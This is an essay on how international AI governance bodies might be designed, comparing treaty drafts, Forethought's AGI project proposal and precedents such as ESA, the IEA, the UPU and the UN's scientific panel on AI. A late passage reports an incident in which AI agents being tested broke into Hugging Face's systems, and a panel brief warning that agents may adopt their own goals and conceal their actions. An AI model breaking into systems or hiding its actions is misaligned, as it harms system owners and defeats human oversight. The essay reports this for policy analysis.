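The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, a branch of the World Bank that insures investors against political risks, adjusts its votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals as groups. Within each group, votes can still depend on money. This could be a compromise for states that want some recognition of contributions but would reject an organisation that rich members control.

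### The November 2025 draft: two powers with vetoes

Scher and colleagues go beyond weighted voting. Their draft treaty from November 2025 would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until the risks are under control. They think a superintelligence built with today's methods could well cause human extinction. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI training, and require approval for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the leading powers would be giving up something they can already do.

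An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. It would set policy, adopt the budget, appoint the Director-General and approve challenge inspections, which check suspected violations. It could adopt proposals only by consensus, so either country could block any proposal. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and propose changes to technical rules. Any single Council member could veto that body's decisions.

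On paper, this is about as much control as a council can have over a subsidiary body. A single objection from above can defeat a decision by the technical body, whereas WAICO's Council would need two-thirds of its voting members to overrule a body it had created. However, that objection can come from one government acting for its own reasons.

The draft makes an exception for emergencies. Suppose the Director-General learns of a training method that makes smaller runs dangerous:

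1. The Director-General decides that waiting would pose a security risk and lowers the upper limit to 10<sup>23</sup>. The new limit applies immediately.
2. It remains in force for 30 days while the Council considers it.
3. If both powers approve, it stays. If either refuses, or if they simply fail to agree in time, the old limit returns.

The same procedure covers the size of chip clusters that need monitoring and the boundaries of prohibited research. Article III of the draft does not settle whether a Council member could use its general veto to end an urgent change before the 30 days are up. It also does not prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same change after it lapses, which could turn a temporary power into a lasting one.

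Because urgent changes lapse, neither power has to live for long under a rule it never accepted. But the old limit may permit more capable models than it did when it was set. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a limit that one power refused to lower for two years would then permit models as capable as those that had previously needed nine times as much computation. The draft bans certain research to slow this trend, but tightening that ban for more than 30 days would also require both powers' consent.

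The two powers could also block individual projects. A training run between the two limits would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, even if it was in another member state, such as India or France. In return, the Council's members would fund the regular budget. Other states could join the debate at some Council sessions by invitation, but could not vote.

### The September 2025 draft: permanent seats and majority votes

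Two months earlier, another version appeared alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Article III of that draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency. This draft shares much of its wording with the November draft, including the 30-day rule, but distributes power very differently.

| | September 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organ of all members | Conference, one vote each | None |
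| Executive Council | 15 states, five of them permanent | United States and China at first |
| Most Council decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Appointing or recalling the Director-General | Two-thirds | Consensus |
| Keeping an urgent change after 30 days | Majority, if 24 hours bring no consensus | Approval of every Council member |
| Who funds the budget | All parties | Council members |

The Conference would decide overall policy, adopt the budget and elect ten Council members for two-year terms. The other five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. A Technical Secretariat would do the work that the November draft gives to its technical body.

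The five permanent members would have no vetoes. With all 15 members voting, eight could approve a challenge inspection in the United States or China against that country's wishes. Ten members make a quorum, so as few as six votes could make an urgent change lasting.

Article XIV of the September draft lets the secretariat, with the support of a Council majority, change specific definitions and methods of implementation, such as the amount of computation at which a limit applies. But changing the voting procedures or the basic purpose of an article requires an amendment. At least a third of the parties must support considering the amendment, and any single party can defeat it by rejecting it. If the Council recommends the amendment, a party's silence for 90 days counts as acceptance.

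The smallest member could therefore veto a change to the voting rules, while the United States could not veto a change to the limits on its own companies. The line between the two kinds of change is also unclear. Lowering a limit a thousandfold would only change a number, but it could turn a restriction on the largest projects into a ban on ordinary university research. A government that had accepted the treaty for its stated purpose would have good reason to object, but it might be outvoted.

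The September draft is therefore fairer to most states, but the states it most needs are less likely to accept it. Scher and colleagues say their two-member Council emulates the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, which oversees nuclear safeguards. That board decides by majority or two-thirds vote, without vetoes, so it is a better precedent for the September draft than for their version.

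### Forethought's proposal: 52% for the United States

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the Intelsat model to building AI instead of preventing it. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. A joint project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project. Forethought describes the note as work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong.

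Votes would follow ownership, which the project would divide as follows:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other founding members
- 10% for all countries "in good standing", half of it in equal shares and half by population
- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

The suggested founders are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries that matter to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China could buy a stake later. Forethought concedes that this arrangement is unjust to most of the world's population, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any international control over the technology.

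Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values developers may build into the AI and when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought summarises the idea as giving other countries real influence over a few decisions while the United States runs things day to day.

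The requirement that six of the nine founders agree could be the only thing stopping the United States from taking major decisions alone. Companies could buy ownership but not votes, and the proposal does not specify whether their shares would still count towards the total. If they did not count, and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. Forethought's main text includes the requirement for founders' agreement, but the draft treaty in its appendix leaves it out.

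Forethought also proposes two safeguards in case the United States decides to ignore the voting rules. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. If technically feasible, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to cooperate to unlock it.

### Whether vetoes shield the states that most need oversight

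The countries that would get the most power under these plans are home to the companies most likely to build dangerous AI. Under the November draft, the Council approves challenge inspections and acts only by consensus, which would seem to let the United States or China block an inspection of its own laboratories.

Scher and colleagues answer that neither power would depend on the Council to catch the other cheating. Each would monitor the other through its own satellites and intelligence services, and could also learn from whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. A country that found a violation could respond with sanctions or stronger measures. They also argue that no AI agreement is viable without both countries, so the design must be acceptable to both.

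A better defence is that the draft treaty itself contains the main prohibition, which a veto cannot lift. If the technical body proposed raising the limit or exempting an American project, China could block the change, and the United States could block an exemption for a Chinese project. Vetoes usually favour existing rules. This is a serious weakness in an organisation that has yet to write its rules, such as WAICO, but partly an advantage in one that starts with a ban.

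This protection depends on the two powers remaining suspicious of each other. If both wanted larger models, they could raise the limit together, and no other government would have a vote. A third Council member with something to lose from a race would make that harder. But Scher and colleagues want to keep the Council small so it can act quickly, and they leave its later membership to negotiation.

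Forethought's shutdown switches are meant to address the same problem in a project with one dominant member. They might work against a sudden breach if they could not be disabled. But half of the computing would be on American soil, and a government planning to take over the data centres would have time to look for a way around the switches. The other founders would be wise to test the switches regularly, and to insist on the right to do so before investing.

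### Why excluded states would comply

Most countries would have no vote under the November draft and a very small one, if any, in Forethought's project. Both plans still depend on these countries not training advanced AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped but there was no enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

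Scher and colleagues reply, in part, that other states would come to fear superintelligence too and would therefore want the agreement to succeed. The agreement would also offer states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. States that stayed out would face export controls on chips, then possibly sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their AI projects. Scher and colleagues think a determined coalition led by the United States and China could bring in or suppress any remaining developer.

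That is plausible while advanced AI requires thousands of specialised chips from a few suppliers, but it becomes less plausible if the necessary computation keeps falling. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside it and built weapons, and North Korea left. Scher and colleagues discuss these cases and regard even one superintelligence outside the agreement as comparable to a large nuclear war. By that standard, an AI agreement would need better compliance than the nuclear treaty has had, so they can hardly treat the consent of smaller states as optional.

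Forethought's proposal relies more on rewards. Countries that did not attack members or train AI without authorisation would receive part of the profits, be able to buy access to some models, and get a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke these conditions would lose all AI-related trade. For a poor country, even a tiny share of a very profitable project could be worth more than an equal vote in an organisation with no money. But Forethought's list of major decisions does not include when to pay out profits, so the United States could presumably decide that alone. A government offered such a share would want the payment schedule in the treaty.

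Under the November draft, the Council could also admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI. This gives an ambitious middle-sized country a reason to build up its AI industry before negotiating, which is contrary to the treaty's purpose.

Taiwan's case also shows that contributions do not settle who gets a vote. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so a rule that rewarded supply would give it a large say. Under two proposals, it would start without a vote because of its relations with China, even though other countries could not easily replace it as a supplier. Scher and colleagues would encourage it to accept inspections and declare itself bound without joining, as it has done with nuclear safeguards. Forethought leaves it off the list of founders to make Chinese participation more likely, though it could buy a stake later.

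## Separate bodies with their own rules under one council

One organisation can also use both equal and weighted votes. A poor state that rejects weighted votes on global rules might tolerate them in a body that buys computers with other countries' money. Huang's approach allows this by placing a council whose members have equal votes above bodies that have their own voting rules.

### Huang's proposal

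Huang's post on Völkerrechtsblog uses the name WAICO but describes a more ambitious organisation than the one 29 states had founded eight days earlier. Huang's version would set binding safety standards for high-risk AI, monitor whether members comply and help settle disputes. Advanced member states would also pay into a technology transfer fund. Like the signed Agreement, the proposal leaves out military AI.

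Huang bases this organisation on four existing types. Huang models its legal authority on treaty bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and its standing committees of specialists on technical bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. As in non-governmental organisations, civil society would have a formal role, through an advisory council that gives governments, developers and affected communities an equal voice. The idea for the two subsidiary bodies comes from joint projects such as CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. States would be equals in the main organs, which Huang thinks would stop the technologically advanced countries from dominating.

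The post covers the Compute Resource Consortium and the Frontier Model Evaluation Facility in a single sentence. Elsewhere Huang mentions a jointly administered "Compute Resource Pool" as a way to redistribute technology, but doesn't say whether the consortium would run it. The answer would affect who should vote. If the computers are meant for poorer countries, those countries need some say in how to share them out, but if a few states are buying computers for their own frontier research, it's reasonable for the buyers to decide.

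Huang also leaves these points open:

- which states could join each body, and whether a state outside the organisation could do so
- who would vote, and by what majority
- who would pay, and who would own the computers
- what the council could approve, refuse or reverse
- whether anyone would have to submit a model for testing.

Huang's blog post relies most on the precedent of CERN. It describes a two-tier structure in which a Council sets the budget and programme while a Scientific Policy Committee evaluates experiments. The committee's scientists assess the merit of proposals but only make recommendations, and the member states decide in the Council. CERN is therefore a weak precedent for a subsidiary body with its own votes, though it is a good one for listening to experts.

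Huang also cites the International Space Station, where each partner keeps jurisdiction over the parts it supplied and the partners agree not to claim damages from one another. This arrangement could suit a consortium whose members linked their own national computers. These members would have much less to vote on than members who bought a machine together.

### A framework treaty and its protocols

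Huang's legal method is well established. The framework treaty sets out general principles and creates permanent organs, and later protocols add more specific duties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, for example, states committed in general terms to protect the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol set limits on particular chemicals two years later.

Klabbers and Morich (2024) explain in *Institutional Governance Mechanisms of Contemporary Regulatory Treaties* that environmental negotiators pioneered permanent forums of this kind because states could typically agree only on broad principles and needed somewhere to work out the detailed rules afterwards. They also argue that treaties in fast-moving fields need constant management to stay relevant, which clearly applies to AI. Huang's own reason is that the IAEA's founding statute took many years to conclude and its members' differing interests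 still often produce deadlock.

This method takes time, because every protocol that is a treaty needs its own ratifications. The council could avoid the wait by setting up the two AI bodies through its own decisions, but this would bypass national parliaments. Klabbers and Morich observe that states sometimes choose a looser conference of treaty parties over a formal organisation, partly because a formal organisation may bring stricter control by parliaments and courts. A government in a hurry to buy computers might prefer a council decision for the same reason. With billions of dollars at stake, parliamentary approval seems worth some delay, at least for the states that would pay.

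### From an enabling clause to a working body

Whichever legal form states choose, they usually set up a separate body in roughly the following way:

1. The parent organisation's treaty or regulations allow one of its organs to create subsidiary bodies. Lawyers call this an enabling clause.
2. The founders write a separate legal text for the new body, and the parent approves it.
3. Each member of the parent decides whether to take part.
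4. The participants vote on the body's business, and the other members do not.
5. The participants pay for the body through a budget of its own or a separate part of the parent's budget.
6. The body reports to the parent, normally once a year.

WAICO's Agreement already contains an enabling clause. Lacking a suitable one can be awkward, as the Asian-Pacific Postal Union (APPU), a regional body for postal services, has found. According to APPU's *RWG Governing Documentation and Archiving Project* (2025), the union must amend its treaty to allow user-funded bodies before it can re-create its cooperative as one. Several members need a long time to approve any treaty change because they may have to translate documents and consult several ministries. The union had planned to adopt a package of amendments at its 2026 congress but concluded that not all members could be ready.

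A broad enabling clause avoids that delay, but it doesn't protect the members who stay out of the new body. The Universal Postal Union has a more careful clause. Under Article 153 of UPU's *General Regulations*, its Postal Operations Council may create bodies that their users fund voluntarily, but only if the Council of Administration, a separate organ of member states, approves. The founding rules of each body must cover six things:

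- its mandate
- who may be a member
- how it makes decisions and relates to other UPU bodies
- voting and representation
- financing
- its secretariat and management.

This is close to a template for Huang's protocols. UPU members had already agreed on the same six items in September 2018, in UPU's *Second Additional Protocol to the General Regulations*. WAICO's Council could adopt a similar list before it creates any subsidiary body. Each body's founders would still choose between equal and weighted votes, but they would have to do so before the body could start work.

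### The European Space Agency: one council, fewer voters

All members of the European Space Agency (ESA) must fund its basic activities and its science programme. Other large projects, such as building rockets and many kinds of satellite, can be optional. Under the ESA convention and its annexes (ESA, 2010), the Council must first accept an optional programme by a majority of all member states. Any state that does not want to take part then has three months to formally declare that it is not interested.

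The participants write a Declaration that sets out the programme's phases, its expected cost, each state's share and the first binding payment. A state that can't accept these terms by the deadline drops out. The Council receives the Declaration only for information, but it must approve the detailed rules for carrying out the programme.

Each ESA member has one vote in the Council but may not vote on matters that exclusively concern an accepted programme in which it takes no part. Suppose ESA had 20 members and eight of them wanted to build a satellite. The Council would need 11 votes to accept the programme, so at least three states that did not plan to join would have to support it. After that, only the eight would vote on matters that concerned the programme alone. Six of them could adopt its annual budget, because that takes two-thirds of the participants.

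Starting a new phase requires the votes of two-thirds of the participants, who must also provide two-thirds of the contributions. The same majority can end the programme. Participants contribute in proportion to national income unless they all agree otherwise. Under this income-based scale, no state can be required to pay more than 25% of the cost, so no state can block a new phase alone, but two large contributors may be able to.

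ESA also lets participants leave if the cost rises more than 20% above the agreed amount. Those that want to continue make new arrangements and report to the Council. A similar clause would be useful for a computing consortium, since chip prices can change a lot while a data centre is being planned. Without it, a small state might reasonably refuse to join because it could not predict or control the final cost.

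Members that stay out of an ESA programme can also block a non-member state from joining it, because that requires a unanimous decision of all ESA members. In an AI organisation, the same rule would stop a few members from sharing the organisation's computers with an outside power without the other members' consent.

These arrangements have lasted. The *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1975) already included the rule that only participants vote. At ESA's ministerial meeting half a century later, states were still subscribing to optional programmes, and some added money to programmes already under way (ESA, 2025).

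Unlike Huang's bodies, an optional programme has no council of its own. ESA's ordinary Council runs it, with fewer states voting, and the agency's Director General and staff carry it out. This removes one source of conflict, because there is no second council that could refuse to obey the first. WAICO could create a separate body more easily than it could copy this arrangement. Article 7 of its Agreement makes no exception for matters in which a member takes no part, so removing that member's vote in the Council would probably require an amendment.

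ESA is also a better precedent than CERN for delegating decisions to a committee. Its Council must authorise a Science Programme Committee to decide on the science programme, which every member funds. The Council keeps control of the total resources and the annual budget.

### The International Energy Agency: autonomy inside the OECD

After the 1973 oil shock, some OECD members wanted a binding plan to store oil and share it in an emergency, but the OECD as a whole was not going to adopt one. In November 1974 its Council instead adopted the *Decision of the Council Establishing an International Energy Agency* (1974), which created the International Energy Agency (IEA) as "an autonomous body within the framework of the Organisation". Sixteen countries took part. The Council normally acts by mutual agreement, so a single member could have stopped the plan. Finland, France and Greece abstained,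 which allowed the others to go ahead.

The participants also signed a separate treaty, so the IEA has two legal foundations. The Council's decision gave it a place in the OECD, including staff and a budget, while the treaty contains the members' detailed obligations on oil. Huang's protocols could follow this model, with a council decision creating each body and a treaty for the states willing to accept firm duties.

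In the treaty text on the Latvian legislation site Likumi.lv, which includes amendments up to 2022, each of the 30 countries listed has three general votes. The countries share another 100 votes according to oil consumption. The United States has 45 of the 190 votes, Japan 17 and Germany 10, while countries that use little oil have only their three general votes. An ordinary majority requires 60% of all the votes, or 114, and half of the general votes cast.

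The six countries with the most votes have 97 and the other 24 have 93, so neither group can decide alone. Most decisions that would impose new obligations on members require unanimity. The treaty therefore allows majority voting mainly on how to carry out what governments have already accepted.

The IEA's Governing Board must review the voting weights every year, but they can be changed only by unanimity. South Korea has one consumption vote and Germany seven, even though South Korea now uses more oil. The weights are out of date, like the World Bank's shares, but at the IEA any single member can block a correction.

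The OECD's control over the IEA's money is mostly formal. The agency's budget is part of the OECD's budget, and the Governing Board submits it to the OECD Council for adoption. But under the OECD decision, adoption requires only the agreement of the participating countries that voted for the proposal in the Board, so neither countries outside the IEA nor participants that lost the Board vote can block it.

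The OECD has more influence over appointments. The Board chooses the agency's Executive Director, but the OECD's Secretary-General must either propose the candidate or agree to the choice. The agency's staff belong to the OECD's secretariat but answer to the IEA's organs for their work. The Board must report to the OECD's Council every year and provide further information if the Council asks. The Council can give the agency new responsibilities, but only if the Board proposes them.

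The treaty text on Likumi.lv lets any two or more IEA members start their own special activity. They can choose different voting rules for it and must divide its costs by unanimous agreement. They only have to keep the Governing Board informed. This leaves two layers, each with its own voters, between the OECD's Council and the people doing the work. An OECD member outside the IEA would find it hard to follow what such a group was doing, let alone influence it.

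The IEA also fits Hooghe and Marks's finding that governments pool less authority in organisations with a broad agenda. The OECD covers most economic policy and normally decides by mutual agreement, while many of the same governments accepted majority votes in the IEA, which dealt with energy. This contrast lends some support to Huang's idea of different rules for different tasks. But the IEA's first members were mostly allies that imported oil and faced the same emergency. States competing to build AI may be much less willing to be outvoted, even on a narrow subject.

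### The FAO's weaker and stronger bodies

The FAO's constitution provides for both weak and strong subsidiary bodies. Under Article VI, the Conference or Council can set up a commission or committee by resolution. These bodies mostly advise and usually rely on the FAO's regular budget, and the FAO can abolish them without a new treaty.

Under Article XIV, the FAO's Conference or Council can approve a separate treaty by a two-thirds majority, and interested states can then accept it. Such treaties set up the foot-and-mouth commission, whose members pay for its administration, and the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission. The tuna commission can adopt binding fishing rules by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, but a member that objects in time is exempt. FAO members that have not joined the commission have no vote in it.

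Once an Article XIV treaty is in force, the FAO cannot rewrite it on its own, because states have accepted it as a treaty. The treaty's text determines what the FAO can still refuse. For example, the FAO Council's say over the foot-and-mouth commission's constitution lets it veto new powers for the commission, but gives it no general right to reverse the commission's decisions.

The evaluation facility could begin as something like an Article VI body, testing models on request and publishing advice. If members later wanted its findings to be binding, they could negotiate a treaty that bound only those who agreed to it. Computing is harder to introduce gradually, because someone has to sign contracts for the building and electricity at the start.

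### The Universal Postal Union: votes for those who pay

The UPU is an organisation of governments, but the members of its cooperatives are mainly postal operators, such as national post offices. One cooperative runs the international express mail service known as EMS. The EMS Cooperative's rules (2021) divide operators into 11 classes by how much express mail they send and receive. The smallest operators each pay 401 to 550 Swiss francs a year and have one vote. The largest handle more than nine million items, and each pays at least 185,000 francs and has 26 votes.

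The largest members therefore pay over 300 times as much as the smallest but have only 26 times as many votes. An operator may also choose a higher class than its traffic requires if it pays that class's minimum fee. A tiny post office could have 26 votes for 185,000 francs, but it could not buy more, so the scale also limits how much influence money can bring.

The cooperative seeks consensus first. If that fails, its general assembly takes a weighted vote, with a simple majority needed for ordinary matters and two-thirds for changes to the rules. Members with unpaid debts lose their votes. The assembly elects a nine-member board to direct the work, and at least two seats go to operators from a group of mostly poorer countries. Each board member has one vote and must act on behalf of the whole cooperative.

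Another cooperative develops postal software. Under UPU's *Rules of Procedure of the Telematics Cooperative* (2022), an operator chooses how much to pay and gets one vote for every 5,000 francs, up to 15 votes. Operators in the least developed countries can have one vote for half that price. Suppliers and other organisations can join as non-voting associate members for 10,000 francs. A computing consortium could admit chip makers and cloud companies on the same terms to get their money and advice without giving them formal control.

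The UPU keeps more control over its cooperatives than the OECD has over the IEA. Its Postal Operations Council must approve any change to a cooperative's rules, and the cooperatives must comply with decisions of the UPU's governing bodies. Under the UPU's general clause, their staff are part of the UPU's secretariat, and the UPU's Director General administers them. The UPU also sets rules on what the cooperatives contribute to its support costs, so that countries don't have to subsidise services they don't use.

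The cooperatives nonetheless organise their own work within the approved rules. They approve their own budgets, subject to the UPU's financial rules, and report once a year. Of the precedents here, they come closest to the combination Huang wants, but they vote on matters such as parcel tracking, where a post office that loses may have to change its software. AI testing is far more sensitive, because a government that loses a vote might have to reveal what its most capable models can do.

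### How the precedents compare

| | Who votes | Majority | Who pays | What the parent can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESA optional programmes | Participating states, one vote each | Usually simple; two-thirds of participants for the budget | Participants, normally by national income | The programme itself, before it starts |
| IEA | Participating states, with votes partly based on oil use | 60% of all votes and half of general votes cast; unanimity for most new obligations | Participants | Its creation, extra responsibilities and the choice of Executive Director, but not the budget |
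| FAO Article XIV bodies | States that accept the body's treaty, usually one vote each | Depends on the treaty; two-thirds for binding tuna rules | Often the body's members | The founding treaty and, for the foot-and-mouth commission, amendments |
| UPU cooperatives | Postal operators, with votes based on fees | Simple; two-thirds to change the rules | Member operators | The cooperative's creation, its rules and any change to them |

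In each case the parent has the most power over the body before it exists. The 16 IEA countries needed the other OECD members not to object in 1974, but they have not needed those members' agreement to a budget since. WAICO's Council should therefore set its conditions before it approves a protocol, because afterwards it could rely only on the powers it had reserved.

### Whether a small club could act for everyone

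Critics of separate bodies can object that a few states would use the organisation's name, staff and reputation, and the other members could not stop them. Money makes the problem worse. Klabbers and Morich note that nearly all international organisations now accept voluntary donations, usually for purposes the donor specifies, and so work partly on the donor's behalf. States in a separate body with its own budget and votes would have even more control over the work than a donor does.

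The OECD housed the IEA, for example, even though a third of the OECD's 24 members stayed out of the agency at first. France boycotted it because French policy was to avoid any group that oil producers might see as a provocation, according to The Press' *New oil agency created* (1974). France had no vote on the agency's decisions and no power over its budget, but oil producers could easily have seen the agency as the work of the whole OECD, to which France belonged.

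But France could have prevented this and chose not to. A small group of WAICO members would also need permission from other members. If 12 of 38 members wanted a computing consortium and every member voted, they would have to persuade 14 others. They would need fewer votes at a poorly attended session, but the Council could guard against that by requiring two-thirds of all members to approve any new body, as ESA does under its convention.

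Supporters can also point out that the club's members would probably go ahead anyway. The 16 oil importers had already negotiated a treaty and could have set up an agency elsewhere. Inside the OECD, they at least had to report to the Council every year. The states that stayed out did not have to pay, and the agency's decisions did not bind them.

The right to join later is perhaps the best protection for states that stay out. The IEA's treaty is open to any OECD member able and willing to meet its requirements, and the Governing Board decides on requests by majority. The amended text on Likumi.lv lists Finland, France and Greece as members. A protocol for an AI body could include a similar right, with published conditions that the founders could not tighten when an unwelcome state applied. Poor states would also need a fee they could afford, as in the UPU's software cooperative, which offers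 a vote at half price.

These replies work better for computing than for evaluation. If seven states share a data centre, the others lose little as long as they do not pay for it. But suppose the seven run the evaluation facility, and it finds that a model from a company in an eighth member state is unsafe. Customers may treat the finding as WAICO's official view, and the company could lose sales around the world, even though the finding does not legally bind the eighth state. The facility's protocol should at least give such a state the right to see the evidence and respond before publication, whether or not it has joined.

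If membership is voluntary, the governments that most need outside testing may stay away. No postal operator has to join the express mail cooperative, but one that stays out loses services it wants. A government that refuses to join an evaluation facility may lose nothing and avoid embarrassment. A council above both AI bodies could change this by making cooperation with the facility a condition for using the shared computers. It would need to write that condition into both protocols at the start, since states that had already paid for the computers would have little reason to accept it later.

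## Bodies of experts and non-government members

China or the United States could easily dismiss an evaluation facility's finding that one of its own companies' models was unsafe if delegates of rival governments had voted on it. Supporters of expert bodies therefore want such findings to come from people who serve in a personal capacity, meaning they take no instructions from a government. Some would also give companies, workers or the public a formal role.

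### Why use experts who take no instructions

Government delegates have to defend their country's position, so other delegates discount what they say even when it is true. Experts who are free to contradict their own governments are easier to believe. But freedom from instructions does not make them fully independent, because a scientist who relies on a ministry's grants or hopes to work for an AI company may still lean towards findings that the ministry or company would welcome.

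Expert bodies also supply knowledge that most governments lack. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the UN's expert body, found that most countries, including many rich ones, do not have the expertise to assess the most capable models. It cited estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15%. A shared body of experts would give every WAICO member the same assessment at little cost. This should also appeal to people who favour equal votes.

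Experts can estimate how often a model ignores its safety instructions, but they have no special authority to decide what rate is acceptable. That depends on how much risk people will accept in return for the benefits. It makes sense for experts to make the estimate and governments to set the limit, although the two tasks overlap in practice because somebody has to choose what to test and what counts as a failure.

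### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) gave the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write one report a year summarising existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI, and may add shorter briefs on topics they choose. Their work should be relevant to policy, but they may not prescribe policy.

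The resolution sets out how the UN chooses the members:

1. The Secretary-General publishes criteria and invites applications. Governments may also nominate people.
2. Candidates disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality.
3. The Secretary-General recommends 40 people, with a balance of regions, genders and disciplines. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.
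4. The General Assembly appoints them.

Members must keep disclosing their interests after they are appointed. But the resolution does not bar people with conflicts of interest or specify who decides whether a conflict is too serious.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. The 40 selected come from universities, companies and civil society, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The UN provides a secretariat but does not review or approve the panel's findings, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

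The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. It chose Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Bengio described the panel's working methods to the General Assembly in June 2026 (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). Members ranked seven working groups in order of preference and could attend any group's meetings. Each group had a volunteer who kept it on schedule but had no extra say, and a smaller editorial group made urgent drafting decisions.

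The panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments, companies and others meet for up to two days a year. The Dialogue cannot amend the report or make rules. Its co-chairs write a summary of each session, and the 2027 co-chairs will also consult governments to agree on priorities. The panel's co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

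### The vote on its members and the first reports

The General Assembly appointed the panel on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The panel still has two American members and two from China. A council of governments could not have had American members if the United States had refused to join.

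Ukraine objected to the Russian member, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a large state-owned bank. But the Assembly voted on the 40 names together, so Ukraine could not oppose one without opposing them all. A separate vote on any challenged candidate would be a better check on conflicts of interest. It would also help governments keep out scientists whose views they dislike, so a challenge should probably require evidence of a conflict.

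By December 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published a preliminary report and at least two briefs. The report, released on 1 July, warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue in May 2027.

The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dealt with an incident in which AI agents (programs that act with little supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concluded that stopping this incident does not show that people can reliably control AI agents, and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal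 their actions. The panel released it on 21 September, only weeks after the events, and needed no government's permission to criticise how a leading American company trains its models. A council that worked by consensus would probably have taken longer, and might not have agreed on any findings.

The other brief covered the skills and resources countries need to benefit from AI. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which listed the brief in November, reports its finding that developing frontier models is not the only route to those benefits. China had urged the panel in February to treat this subject as a "core issue", and the panel did not include it among the topics for future briefs it named in July. Many developing countries also wanted the panel to prioritise the subject, so the brief is hardly evidence that China gave instructions. But it does show how hard it is for outsiders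 to tell whether a panel is listening to governments or giving in to them.

Members who are independent of governments still have to compromise with one another. Ressa told the Assembly that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point in it. A government that wants to know how bad things could get would also need to see the minority views.

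### Whether governments should approve the text

Governments would have had much more control over what the panel publishes under a proposal made in April 2025, while states were still negotiating the resolution. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), from the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University, suggested that a committee of 15 to 20 experts write the annual report and a council of 40 member states review it. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its dissent, but each change to the text would need a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes if all 40 states voted.

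The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives individual governments more power. Scientists write its full reports, which governments accept without editing each sentence. But governments go through the short summary for policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus, with the scientists present to check that it still matches the full report. A single government can therefore hold up a sentence. In 2014 governments removed graphs grouping countries' emissions by income from one summary, though the material remained in the full report.

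Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, so they cannot easily disown them later. Morse and colleagues also value political support, since they expect it to give a report more influence on policy. But they want a faster procedure because AI changes quickly and their proposed report would appear every year.

The proposal has a weakness at the last step, where the council would also have to approve the finished report, by two-thirds if it could not reach consensus. An amendment would need the votes of 27 of the 40 states, but 14 states could threaten to reject the whole report unless the others accepted a change. The council could avoid this by agreeing in advance to publish the experts' text on a fixed date, with or without its approval.

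The General Assembly did not create a political council. Governments can comment on the panel's reports but cannot change them, which makes the reports easier to ignore. This arrangement still looks like the better choice for the UN, given the vote in February. Under the IPCC's procedure, a government that objected to the panel's existence could have contested every sentence of its summary.

### Civil aviation: experts draft, governments adopt

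Binding rules need more consent from governments than a scientific report does. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, has a way to obtain it while leaving the technical drafting to experts. Its Council of 36 states appoints an Air Navigation Commission of about 20 specialists. Governments nominate the commissioners, but they are supposed to use their own expertise and not represent their countries. A new safety standard goes through these steps:

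1. Specialist groups under the Commission draft the standard, and the Commission asks all member states for comments.
2. The Commission recommends a final text to the Council.
3. The Council adopts it if two-thirds of all its members, or 24 states, vote in favour.
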